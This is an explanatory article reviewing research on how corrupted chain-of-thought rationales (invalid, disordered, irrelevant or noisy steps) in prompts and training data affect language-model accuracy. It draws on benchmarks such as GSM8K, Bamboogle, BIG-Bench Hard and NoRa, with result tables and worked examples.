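# Does chain-of-thought reasoning help language models when its steps are invalid or irrelevant?

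## What counts as a faulty rationale, and how its effect is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The text a person supplies at the start is called the prompt. When the prompt ends in a question, the model can answer immediately (direct answering) or after writing intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps often make the final answer much more accurate on arithmetic and logic problems.

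Several groups of researchers have deliberately corrupted the reasoning steps, and models have sometimes kept part of the gain from chain-of-thought. The size of the remaining gain is evidence about whether the steps help because of their content, their form, or only the extra computation used to write them.

### Where the method came from and where it helps

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write their working in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text showed each step of school addition, units first with a carried 1, then tens, before giving the total of 86. Large enough models learned to add this way, while models trained on sums without working failed at every size tested. Using a scratchpad also improved accuracy in evaluating polynomials, from 31.8% to 50.7% with training, and from 8.8% to 20.1% when a much larger model had only four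 examples in its prompt.

Their explanation starts from a limit in the architecture. A model does a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, so if it has to answer immediately, a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. Extra tokens give the model more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results, and writing down a definite digit stops small errors from building up. Not all of these benefits depend on the steps being right, since a wrong carry is useless as a stored result but takes as much computation to produce as the correct one.

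*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) got a similar effect without training, by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. Each example, or demonstration, has a question, a rationale (the written steps) and an answer. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the rationale first gives the number of new balls, 6, and then adds it to the 5. The comparison prompts left out the rationales. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Adding rationales raised accuracy from 15.6% to 46.9% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. According to the textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),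 the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helps on many benchmarks without any demonstrations, though often by less than a prompt written for the task.

A much harder test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It has 15 questions, lasts three hours, and requires an integer from 0 to 999 as the answer to each question, according to the Mathematical Association of America's description, *AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Competitions)*.

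Chain of thought improves accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering from 110 papers. The average improvement was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories together, accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. Measuring how much of the improvement is lost when the steps are faulty requires tasks where chain of thought helps, so Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) chose such benchmarks for *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*.

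In 2022, the benefit of writing out steps depended heavily on model size. PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored slightly worse on GSM8K with steps than without (4.1% against 4.9%), and Wei and colleagues observed that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains. Steps no longer fail to help small models in general. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that a LLaMA model of the same size averaged 69% over 25 tasks with steps and 46% without, although it still did better on some tasks when answering directly.

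### Three places where a fault can enter

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Mind*, write the production of an answer as one rule that the model applies over and over:

M(p, q, a₁ … aₜ) = aₜ₊₁

Here p is the prompt with its demonstrations, q is the question, a₁ … aₜ is the response so far, and M is the model, which returns the next token. Spoiled demonstrations change p, a spoiled step in the model's own reasoning changes a₁ … aₜ, and spoiled training traces change M. A trace is a rationale used as training data, or one that a model writes after training on such data.

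Faults in a demonstration and faults in the model's own rationale can have different effects. After a faulty demonstration, the model still writes a new rationale for the new question and need not repeat the fault. Wang and colleagues found that invalid demonstrations can still help, so examples can be useful without teaching the model correct reasoning. Their finding doesn't establish whether the model's own steps need to be right.

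To test that, an experimenter has to stop the model before it answers, alter a step it has already written, and let it continue. The altered step lowers accuracy only if the model carries the error forward. The model may instead correct the step, or answer from the question without using the steps.

Faulty rationales in training data have more lasting effects than those in a prompt because they change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model may well answer correctly when its prompt contains eight absurd demonstrations, yet write absurd reasoning of its own after training on eight thousand.

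Training on traces takes two main forms. One is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model a question followed by a trace and an answer, and adjusts the weights to make each token of the trace and answer more probable. Training reduces the sum of −log P(token | question, earlier tokens) over these tokens. The sum doesn't depend on whether a step is true, so a false step affects the weights as much as a true one. The steps usually affect the weights more than the answer does, because a trace is usually much longer. Cobbe and colleagues found that a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of GSM8K test problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, including the steps, and 5.2% after fine-tuning on final answers only.

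In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model writes its own attempts at each question. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program doesn't check the steps, so a false step in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the rest of the attempt. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), the long reasoning of current models came from reinforcement learning in OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek-R1 brought the capability to models whose weights anyone can download. Developers can also run this training on a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which case the model starts with the faults it learned from the fine-tuning traces.

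### Four properties of a rationale

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a teacher has left after starting with 3 boxes of 12 and giving 5 pencils away. A sound rationale would be "3 × 12 = 36 pencils. 36 − 5 = 31 pencils left. The answer is 31."

This rationale is valid because each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and together they lead to the answer. It is coherent because the steps are ordered so that each relies only on what precedes it. It is relevant because it concerns the quantities, entities and goal of the question. It also ends in the correct answer, which is separate from the other three properties. Each line below removes one of these four properties.

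| What the experimenter spoils | Faulty version |
|---|---|
| Validity | 3 + 12 = 15 pencils. 15 − 5 = 31 pencils left. The answer is 31. |
| Coherence | 36 − 5 = 31 pencils left. 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. The answer is 31. |
| Relevance | 4 coaches of 20 seats have 80 seats. 80 − 7 = 73 seats free. The answer is 31. |
| Correct answer | 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. 36 − 5 = 31 pencils left. The answer is 13. |

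The properties are distinct but not fully independent. The disordered version contains two true equations, and its only fault is that it uses 36 before calculating it. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of how researchers grade rationales, count such a step as valid because it ultimately follows from the question. They add that many other authors treat coherence as part of validity. Real examples can also be borderline. One of Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales subtracts a 6 that appears nowhere earlier. They treat this as a fault of validity, but it would also be a fault of coherence under Lee and Hockenmaier's definition.

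Relevance is harder to isolate. The arithmetic about train seats is correct, but it does not answer a question about pencils, so an irrelevant rationale is never fully valid, even if its steps follow from one another. It can end on 31, which is the correct answer but does not follow from the steps, or on 73, which follows from the steps but is wrong. When Wang and colleagues replaced both the story and the numbers, they let the answer change too. That version of their prompt therefore lacks both relevance and a correct answer, and its score cannot be used to separate their effects.

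Models can reach correct answers through invalid steps even when no one has altered their rationales. Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found all but two sound. Of 50 rationales that led to wrong answers, 46% were almost right, with flaws such as a calculation error or one missing step. For Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Lee and Hockenmaier cite a much higher figure of 51.8% for invalid traces with correct answers. The figures come from different models and graders, so the size of the gap means little, but a correct answer is weak evidence of valid steps on difficult problems.

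Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue on similar grounds that evaluators should grade the steps as well as the answer. They distinguish validity from faithfulness, which many researchers use to mean whether a rationale reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model could get 31 from the question alone and then write correct steps that it didn't use. This rationale would be valid, but adding errors to it would not change the answer.

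An irrelevant rationale is easily confused with an irrelevant sentence in the question, which is a different fault. If the pencil problem also said that the teacher owns 9 rulers, the answer would still be 31 and the sound rationale above would still hold; the model would need only to ignore the rulers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added such sentences to 100 easy GSM8K problems in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. Across all types of added sentence, each prompting method consistently solved at most 18% of the problems it had solved in their original form.

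The weakness persists in recent models. In *DAGGER* (2026), models specialised for reasoning lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points when such distractors were added to mathematics problems in Bangla. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) traced the failure in a Llama model to the stage where it determines which operations the problem requires. These results all concern distractors in the question. In experiments on faulty rationales, the question contains no distractors, and a model misled by a mention of rulers in the question might be unaffected by a demonstration about train seats.

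### Retained accuracy and retained gain

Measuring the effect of a fault takes three accuracies on the same questions. A_sound is accuracy with intact rationales, A_faulty is accuracy with spoiled ones, and A_direct is accuracy with none. What "none" means depends on where the fault enters. For demonstrations it means examples with answers alone, and for training it means a model that trained on answers alone, like the one that scored 5.2% for Cobbe and colleagues. Two ratios follow:

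Retained accuracy = A_faulty / A_sound

Retained gain = (A_faulty − A_direct) / (A_sound − A_direct)

Shi and colleagues' "normalized accuracy" has the same form as retained accuracy, but with questions that contain distracting information in place of faulty rationales. Wang and colleagues also use retained accuracy for their headline result, that invalid demonstrations keep "over 80-90%" of the performance. This ratio overstates the benefit of faulty steps because it includes the accuracy the model could reach without any steps.

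| | A_direct | A_sound | A_faulty | Retained accuracy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 77% |
| Task 2 | 60% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 20% |
| Task 3 | 70% | 80% | 64% | 80% | −60% |

Retained accuracy is 80% on all three tasks, but the faulty steps don't help equally. They provide most of the benefit of sound steps on Task 1 and little of it on Task 2. On Task 3, the model would be more accurate if it answered directly.

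Retained gain is unreliable when the gain is small, because it divides by the gain. On 800 questions (the number Wang and colleagues drew from GSM8K), an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. That error is small next to the 31 points that GPT-3 gained in Wei and colleagues' experiment. But if sound steps add only 2 points, as they might on a commonsense test, the ratio is mostly noise.

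The measured effect also depends heavily on how the experimenter obtains A_direct. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. When they asked 29 models for only the final answer, without any working, long replies were common, and on mathematics about two-thirds of the long replies contained real reasoning steps. They compared these requested answers with forced ones, for which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, chain of thought raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones.

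If a fault in the rationales lowered that model's score by 2 points, its retained gain would be 26% with the requested baseline but 88% with the forced one. This problem is probably smaller in experiments that use demonstrations. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, five examples that gave answers without rationales cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, and Wei and colleagues used examples of this kind for their baseline. The baseline is mainly in doubt for recent models that are only told to answer directly, and the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

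## Prompt examples with invalid, disordered or irrelevant reasoning

Later work on faulty demonstrations usually starts from an experiment that Wang and colleagues published in December 2022. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, so the results describe models of that time. They tested it on 800 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and on all 125 questions in Bamboogle, which require combining several facts. In one Bamboogle demonstration, the question is who Dambar Shah's grandchild was. The first step of the correct rationale is that Dambar Shah's child was Krishna Shah, and the second is that Krishna Shah's child was Rudra Shah.

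Wang and colleagues split every rationale into "bridging objects" and "language templates". Bridging objects are the items the model needs to reach the answer, which are numbers and equations in arithmetic and names in factual questions. Language templates are the words around them. This split let the researchers corrupt either component while leaving the other intact.

### One problem, four rationales

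One of the eight GSM8K demonstrations asks how many chocolates are left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42 and they ate 35. Shortened, its main versions were:

| Version | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Sound | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. After eating 35 they had 74 − 35 = 39. The answer is 39. |
| Invalid | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 were left. The answer is 39. |
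| No coherence | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. Leah began with 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister with 35. In total they had 42. The answer is 39. |
| No relevance | Patricia will donate 19 inches of hair and wants to keep 31. She has 29. She needs 19 + 31 = 50, so 50 − 29 = 21 more. The answer is 21. |

Wang and colleagues wrote invalid rationales by hand for every demonstration in the prompt. They kept the opening facts from the question, then wrote steps that don't lead to the answer. The figure of 10 extra chocolates is correct but doesn't help answer the question, and the 6 has no basis.

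These "invalid" rationales are still partly correct. Every equation in the eight arithmetic demonstrations is true, and the mistakes are in the choice of what to add or subtract. Seven of the eight also reach the right answer, while the other, a problem about golf balls, ends on 37 instead of 33. Only two of the four invalid Bamboogle demonstrations reach the right answer. One of the others gives intoxication as the cause of death of Versus's founder, Gianni Versace, who was actually shot.

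They made the other versions more mechanically. They destroyed coherence by shuffling numbers and phrases into the wrong places, and relevance by drawing new numbers at random and taking the wording from an unrelated GSM8K solution. They also applied each change to only the numbers or only the wording, so that one prompt kept Leah's chocolates but had the wrong numbers, and another kept the numbers 32, 42 and 35 but described Patricia's hair.

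### How much each fault cost

The Bamboogle scores below are F1 scores, which measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy | Retained gain | Bamboogle F1 | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | – | 20.6 | – |
| Sound rationales | 48.5 | 100% | 45.2 | 100% |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 73% | 39.4 | 76% |
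| Numbers or names out of order | 35.8 | 62% | 37.4 | 68% |
| Numbers or names irrelevant | 27.5 | 37% | 34.0 | 54% |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 31% | 32.1 | 47% |
| Wording irrelevant | 32.8 | 53% | 29.4 | 36% |
| No coherence in either | 23.1 | 23% | 33.8 | 54% |
| No relevance in either | 11.0 | −13% | 23.9 | 13% |

On GSM8K, invalid demonstrations kept 81% of the accuracy (39.5 / 48.5) but 73% of the gain over direct answering (24.1 / 33.1 points). The upper end of the published "80-90%" comes from a different measure, the share of correct intermediate numbers or names that the model produced. On GSM8K, this share fell only from 43.9% to 39.8%. This measure can't be used to calculate how much of a gain survived, because a model that answers directly writes no intermediate steps and so provides no baseline.

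The 9-point loss is modest, but it isn't noise. On 196 of the 800 questions, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer. It was the invalid prompt on 62 of them, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that validity has little connection with the quality of the model's answers, and the sound prompt on the other 134. Chance would almost never produce so uneven a split. On Bamboogle, the split was 14 to 6 in favour of sound rationales, which chance could explain.

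On GSM8K, the model scored 11.0% when the rationales in its demonstrations were irrelevant, compared with 15.4% when it answered directly, with no rationales. When only the numbers or only the story was changed, it scored well above direct answering, so either component could partly connect the rationale to its question. On Bamboogle, the model scored 3.3 points higher with fully irrelevant rationales than with direct answering, but that is a difference of about four answers out of 125.

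Wang and colleagues conclude that order matters much more than validity, but their shuffling also makes the rationale false. In the disordered version, Leah begins with 39 chocolates and the two sisters have 42 between them, and neither statement is true. The shuffled rationales are therefore invalid as well as incoherent, and more obviously nonsensical than the ones labelled "invalid". A cleaner test of order would rearrange whole, true steps without changing them, as some later experiments did with training data. The 2022 figures do show that some invalid rationales lowered scores by 9 points and others by 25.

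### What the model copied

The model's own rationales explain much of these differences. Those it wrote after invalid demonstrations looked just like those it wrote after sound ones, and when it reached the right answer, its steps were nearly always valid. Wang and colleagues inspected 20 GSM8K questions that the model answered correctly only with the sound prompt and 20 that it answered correctly only with the invalid prompt. The mistakes were similar in both groups. Calculation errors made up 20% in each, and most of the rest were misread questions or a missing step.

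When the demonstrations were irrelevant, the model wrote about something other than the question in 15 of 20 inspected outputs, often cats and dogs or passengers and buses. When the demonstrations had disordered wording, 14 of 20 outputs were disordered too. The model copied irrelevance and disorder from its demonstrations but mostly did not copy invalid reasoning.

One possible reason is that the invalid rationales are wrong in different ways, so they have no common method to copy. One multiplies the cars in a car park, and another divides the number of trees by six workers, although the number of workers isn't given in the question. In contrast, all eight irrelevant rationales are short sums about something other than their question, which is an easy pattern to continue.

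This also explains how an irrelevant rationale can do more harm than an irrelevant example. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) tested arithmetic questions using demonstrations that paired commonsense questions with sensible rationales. These demonstrations brought a substantial gain when both sets of questions were multiple-choice, but a much smaller one when the arithmetic questions required a number. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave more recent models demonstrations about sports or coin flips, followed by GSM8K questions. The models still wrote mathematical reasoning about the question they were asked, and some of these prompts did nearly as well as proper arithmetic demonstrations. In both experiments, each rationale addressed its own question, although the demonstrations came from a different task. The rationale about Patricia's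 hair had nothing to do with the question above it, and the model likewise wrote reasoning unrelated to the question it was asked.

### Demonstrations as a format

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned little about reasoning from its demonstrations. They think it had already learned to reason in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and that the demonstrations mainly specify a form for the output (steps, in order, about the question). They also point out that if the task in the prompt is to write invalid rationales, the model failed to learn it, and may ignore other unusual instructions in the same way.

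Their results with three other models fit this account. All figures are accuracies on GSM8K in percent.

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Sound | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| No coherence | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| No relevance | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

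Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on many tasks, including arithmetic with written steps. On GSM8K, it gained about 42 points from rationales of any kind, even irrelevant ones. For this model, the demonstrations there did little more than determine whether it answered at once or wrote out steps. Plain PaLM and the two OpenAI models depended more on what their examples contained. On Bamboogle, Flan-PaLM's score fell from 56.9 to 51.9 with irrelevant rationales, but the test has so few questions that the drop may be due to chance.

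If demonstrations draw out skills that the model already has, faulty ones should reduce performance more on tasks for which it has few relevant skills. GSM8K is a poor test for this effect because grade-school arithmetic is very common in pretraining data. Wang and colleagues call for tests on less familiar tasks for this reason.

### Harder tasks

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded to a different complaint, that the earlier tests covered only a few, fairly easy tasks. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a group of 23 tasks on which the best earlier models had scored below the average human rater, including evaluating logical expressions and understanding dates. Each prompt had three demonstrations, and each task had roughly 200 to 250 questions. They tested only Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained heavily on computer code.

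Each invalid rationale was written once, without any attempt to improve it, and kept the correct answer. One demonstration evaluates "not ((not not True))" using the false rule that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. The rule reduces "not not True" to "not True", and applying it again gives False, which happens to be correct. Averaged over the 23 tasks, prompts with sound rationales did best, those with invalid rationales came close behind, and both beat prompts with answers alone.

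While preparing their prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in three of the published demonstrations that they had meant to use as valid examples. In an arithmetic example, −41 became −61 without explanation, and the rationale gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123. (It is 183. The correct answer to the problem was 123, the product of −41 and −3.) Another example put a walker at the wrong coordinates, and the third only misspelt a name in a puzzle about liars. The people who had written the prompts confirmed all three errors. They are a hint, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, that demonstrations needn't be correct, but the hint is weak because a few slips in otherwise good examples are very different from invalid reasoning throughout.

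Accuracy also varied enormously from task to task, and on some tasks the three kinds of prompt ranked in a different order than they did on average. Most of Codex's improvement from chain of thought came from the algorithmic tasks. On the language tasks it gained little or lost accuracy. Including tasks where sound rationales don't help makes the average gap between sound and invalid rationales smaller than the gap on tasks where the steps matter. The invalid rationales also kept useful material. For example, the one about double negatives begins by correctly stating the order in which to apply brackets, "not", "and" and "or". The experiment therefore supports the claim that Codex tolerated false steps in demonstrations that stayed on the subject and ended correctly, but the claim that completely illogical rationales do no significant harm is too strong.

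### Wrong steps that do hurt

Two other groups had altered demonstrations before Wang and colleagues published, and their results are less uniform. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) mainly tested a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. They inserted false statements, such as that 5 + 3 = 7 or that two days after 2 February is 6 February. In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested four models on GSM8K and two simple puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to join the last letters of two words. In the other, it has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after two people have each either flipped it or left it alone.

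| Model | Task | Answers only | Sound | Wrong steps | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-62B (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh) | GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 83% |
| PaLM-62B | Dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 | 97% |
| PaLM-62B | Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 | 129% |
| PaLM-62B | Sports | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 | −111% |
| text-davinci-002 (Ye and colleagues) | GSM8K | 26.5 | 57.5 | 16.5 | −32% |
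| OPT-175B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 32.5 | 18.5 | 48% |
| text-davinci-002 | Last letters | 16.0 | 100 | 99.5 | 99% |
| text-davinci-001 | Coin flips | 68.0 | 100 | 52.0 | −50% |

Ye and colleagues' GSM8K score for text-davinci-002 is the hardest result to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' findings. Wrong rationales left the model 10 points below direct answering in Ye and colleagues' tests but 24 points above it in Wang and colleagues', although both used the same set of problems and included the same example about chocolates in the prompt.

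Ye and colleagues' demonstration has a false sum and a false answer (32 + 42 = 62, then 62 − 35 = 27), whereas Wang and colleagues' has true sums and, in seven cases out of eight, a true answer. A model that imitates false addition will get its own sums wrong, but it may not imitate a useless subtraction. False sums can't be the whole explanation, though, because they lowered PaLM-62B's score by only 3 points. The wrong final answers may have mattered more, but Ye and colleagues didn't test them separately from the false sums. Their scores are all multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 questions, so small differences between them mean little, though the drop from 57.5% to 16.5% is large enough to matter.

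Ye and colleagues also replaced intermediate results with blanks, for example "32+42=_", and kept the correct final answer. These demonstrations contained nothing false, but text-davinci-002 still fell to 29.5% on GSM8K with one pattern of blanks and 27.5% with another, losing nearly all of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. This is probably because the model left blanks too, and so lacked the results it needed for its next step. On the last-letters puzzle, where it could do the missing step in a single step, it stayed at 100%. The "format" that demonstrations set therefore includes writing results down, which can matter more for accuracy than whether the particular results in the examples are true.

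Arithmetic examples don't have to explain addition, but in the sports task, only the rationales in the prompt show the model how to choose between yes and no. The model judges whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. A sound rationale names the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to, and the answer is yes if they match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced basketball with soccer in these rationales, the examples no longer showed this rule, and PaLM-62B scored 46.0%, slightly below chance.

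Their other changes support the same conclusion. Replacing the numbers in GSM8K rationales with Greek letters, in both the question and the steps, barely lowered accuracy, from 27.4% to 25.7%. Giving the rationale different people and objects from the question, so that Shawn's toys became Teddy's cookies, lowered it to 16.6%, even though the text and arithmetic were still sound and only the link to the question was lost. Wang and colleagues fairly object that in most of these prompts the rationale stayed correct because the question changed with it. The Greek-letter result is therefore evidence about whether particular numbers matter, not about the effect of invalid reasoning.

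*What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh, 2023), a revised version of the study, concludes that how much the accuracy of examples matters depends on how much they have to explain the task. Inaccurate examples lowered accuracy on some tasks and raised it on others. This conclusion summarizes the evidence from 2022 and 2023 better than the claim that validity doesn't matter or the claim that models follow the steps they are shown.

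### More examples and newer models

All of these prompts were short. Yang and colleagues increased the number of faulty demonstrations and found that models tolerate only a limited number. On GSM8K, they kept the correct answers but swapped plus with minus and times with divide in the steps. On a date task, they shifted the dates in the steps by 30 days. Four or five such examples gave hardly different accuracy from sound ones, but with 40, accuracy fell by about half on both tasks. On the coin-flip task, it stayed fairly stable, perhaps because there were only two possible answers, so the model could learn from the correct answers and ignore the steps.

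This is difficult to reconcile with a pure format account. Forty demonstrations have the same format as four, so if the model learned only the format, the extra 36 should have done no harm. Yang and colleagues propose that pretrained habits dominate when examples are few, and that the examples gain influence as they accumulate. The errors in their demonstrations were also more regular than those in Wang and colleagues' demonstrations, since a swapped operator is wrong in the same way every time. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this regularity from that of the number of examples.

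The 2022 setup is less informative for newer models, because they write out steps without any examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) traced much of the apparent benefit of demonstrations on GSM8K to the scoring. Common test software took the last number in a reply as the answer, and models without examples often put their answer elsewhere. After the researchers corrected this, strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series did as well or better with only an instruction to reason step by step as they did with demonstrations. Replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, seldom made much difference. This doesn't show that the benefit of demonstrations survives faulty reasoning, because these models didn't benefit from demonstrations in the first place. Weaker and older models, including LLaMA2-7B, still improved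 considerably with sound examples.

Even relevant examples with correct answers can lower accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% with the question alone, at most 74.2% with human-written examples, and 83.6% when the examples were its own correct solutions. Both sets of examples were relevant and led to correct answers, so the most likely cause of the drop is that the model had to imitate an unfamiliar style. The difference was small for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 88.6% with the question alone and at most 87.6% with human-written examples.

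In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in demonstrations but kept every example correct. For instance, they added the marbles' weight to a problem about counting marbles and left the steps and answer unchanged. Such examples substantially lowered accuracy in some settings, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. Correct reasoning is therefore not always necessary for a demonstration to help, and it does not guarantee that the demonstration will help.

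Models trained for long reasoning don't always ignore their examples either. *From Harm to Help* (2025) documents cases in which a demonstration and a question shared much of their wording, and the model treated them as the same problem. It copied intermediate steps from the demonstration, and sometimes the final conclusion.

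## Wrong and irrelevant steps in examples for unfamiliar tasks

Faulty steps should do more harm on unfamiliar tasks, where the model can learn the rule only from its prompt, than on tasks it already knows, where it can ignore a bad example. This difference would explain some of the conflicting results of the early prompt experiments, such as the modest harm on many word problems and the severe harm on the sports task.

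One way to write this down is to treat the model as guessing which task its prompt shows:

p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × p(examples | task)

p(task) is the probability that the model assigns to a task, based on its training, before it processes any examples. This probability is high for ordinary arithmetic, so a few odd examples barely affect which task the model infers. When the task is rare, the probability is low, and the inference depends almost entirely on how clearly the examples indicate that task.

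Besides examples with faulty steps, Yang and colleagues tested examples with correct steps and false answers. On coin flips, they swapped yes and no in every answer, a rule that a model can learn, and accuracy fell fastest on this task as they added examples. On GSM8K and the date task, they used random false answers, with no rule to learn, and accuracy fell more slowly.

A stricter test needs tasks that the model can barely do without examples. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoRa, a dataset with several such tasks. Its 26,391 questions cover adding in base 9 and base 11, translating commands such as "walk right twice" into action codes, and identifying family relations (what is Chris to Frances, if Chris is her husband's son's son?). The command task has two versions, one of which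 requires longer translations than any in the examples. The main model tested was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, with three examples in the prompt and 300 test questions per task, each asked five times.

### A base-9 addition with two extra sums

Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. One of the demonstrations adds 86 and 57, with two inserted steps:

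1. Add the last digits: 6 + 7 = 13 in base 10.
2. *Inserted:* 13 + 8 = 21.
3. 13 is one nine with 4 left over, so write 4 and carry 1.
4. Add the next digits and the carry: 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. That is one nine with 5 left over, so write 5 and carry 1.
5. *Inserted:* 5 + 9 = 14.
6. The leading digit is 1, so the answer is 154.

The answer is correct and doesn't depend on either inserted sum. But a model that treated the first one as part of the method would divide 21 by 9, write 3, carry 2 and get 163.

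Zhou and colleagues call such steps "inaccurate thoughts" because they are false in base 9, which has no digit 9. But they are true in base 10, and the sound steps also add in base 10 before converting, so the label "inaccurate" makes the error sound cruder than it was. Their "irrelevant thoughts" are facts about something else, such as the names of the five oceans after a line that ends in 5. Both kinds of noise leave the question, the answer and all eight sound steps in place, so a person could solve the problem by skipping the extra lines. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had replaced the sound steps.

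GPT-3.5 scored 7.2% when it was told to reason step by step but given no examples. Zhou and colleagues use the same ratio as retained gain, with this score as the baseline, so their ratio measures how much of the benefit of the *examples* remains.

| Inserted steps per example | Accuracy, irrelevant | Retained gain | Accuracy, inaccurate | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | 100% | 46.4 | 100% |
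| 1 | 46.4 | 100% | 34.8 | 70% |
| 2 | 40.0 | 84% | 24.8 | 45% |
| 3 | 34.2 | 69% | 15.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 30.5 | 59% | 11.1 | 10% |
| 5 | 28.8 | 55% | 6.8 | −1% |
| 6 | 25.3 | 46% | 6.2 | −3% |

One irrelevant fact in the examples didn't lower the score, but one useless sum lowered it by almost 12 points, and with six useless sums the examples didn't help at all. Random sampling doesn't explain the drop, because even when the model always chose its most probable token, it scored 61.0% with sound examples and 5.0% with the most inaccurate ones.

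The sums may do much more harm than the facts about oceans because they look like steps in the calculation, and the model may copy them. Their closeness to the subject does not alone explain the difference. In another test, irrelevant statements about number systems did less harm than facts from physics or chemistry, with accuracies of 33.0% and 26.6% respectively at the highest noise level. In one published transcript, GPT-3.5 saw a single demonstration with inaccurate steps and then had to add 67 and 25 in base 9. It worked out both columns correctly, but then wrote an extra "1 + 1 + 0 = 2" and answered 203. Without any examples, it had given the correct answer, 103.

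Another possibility is that each inserted sum, being true in base 10, is evidence for the wrong task. Zhou and colleagues' theoretical analysis has room for this. In it, a model can identify the task when

Σ KLᵢ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε + ξ(δ)

where θ* is the task that the examples show, θ is any rival task, and each KL term measures how differently the two tasks predict the i-th token of an example. The left side is the evidence for the right task. On the other side, ε reflects how unlike ordinary text the prompt is, and ξ(δ) grows with δ, the share of noisy steps. But Zhou and colleagues assume that growth without deriving it, so the inequality can't predict how much a given step will hurt. Counting how many wrong answers were base-10 sums (143 for 86 + 57) would be a more direct check.

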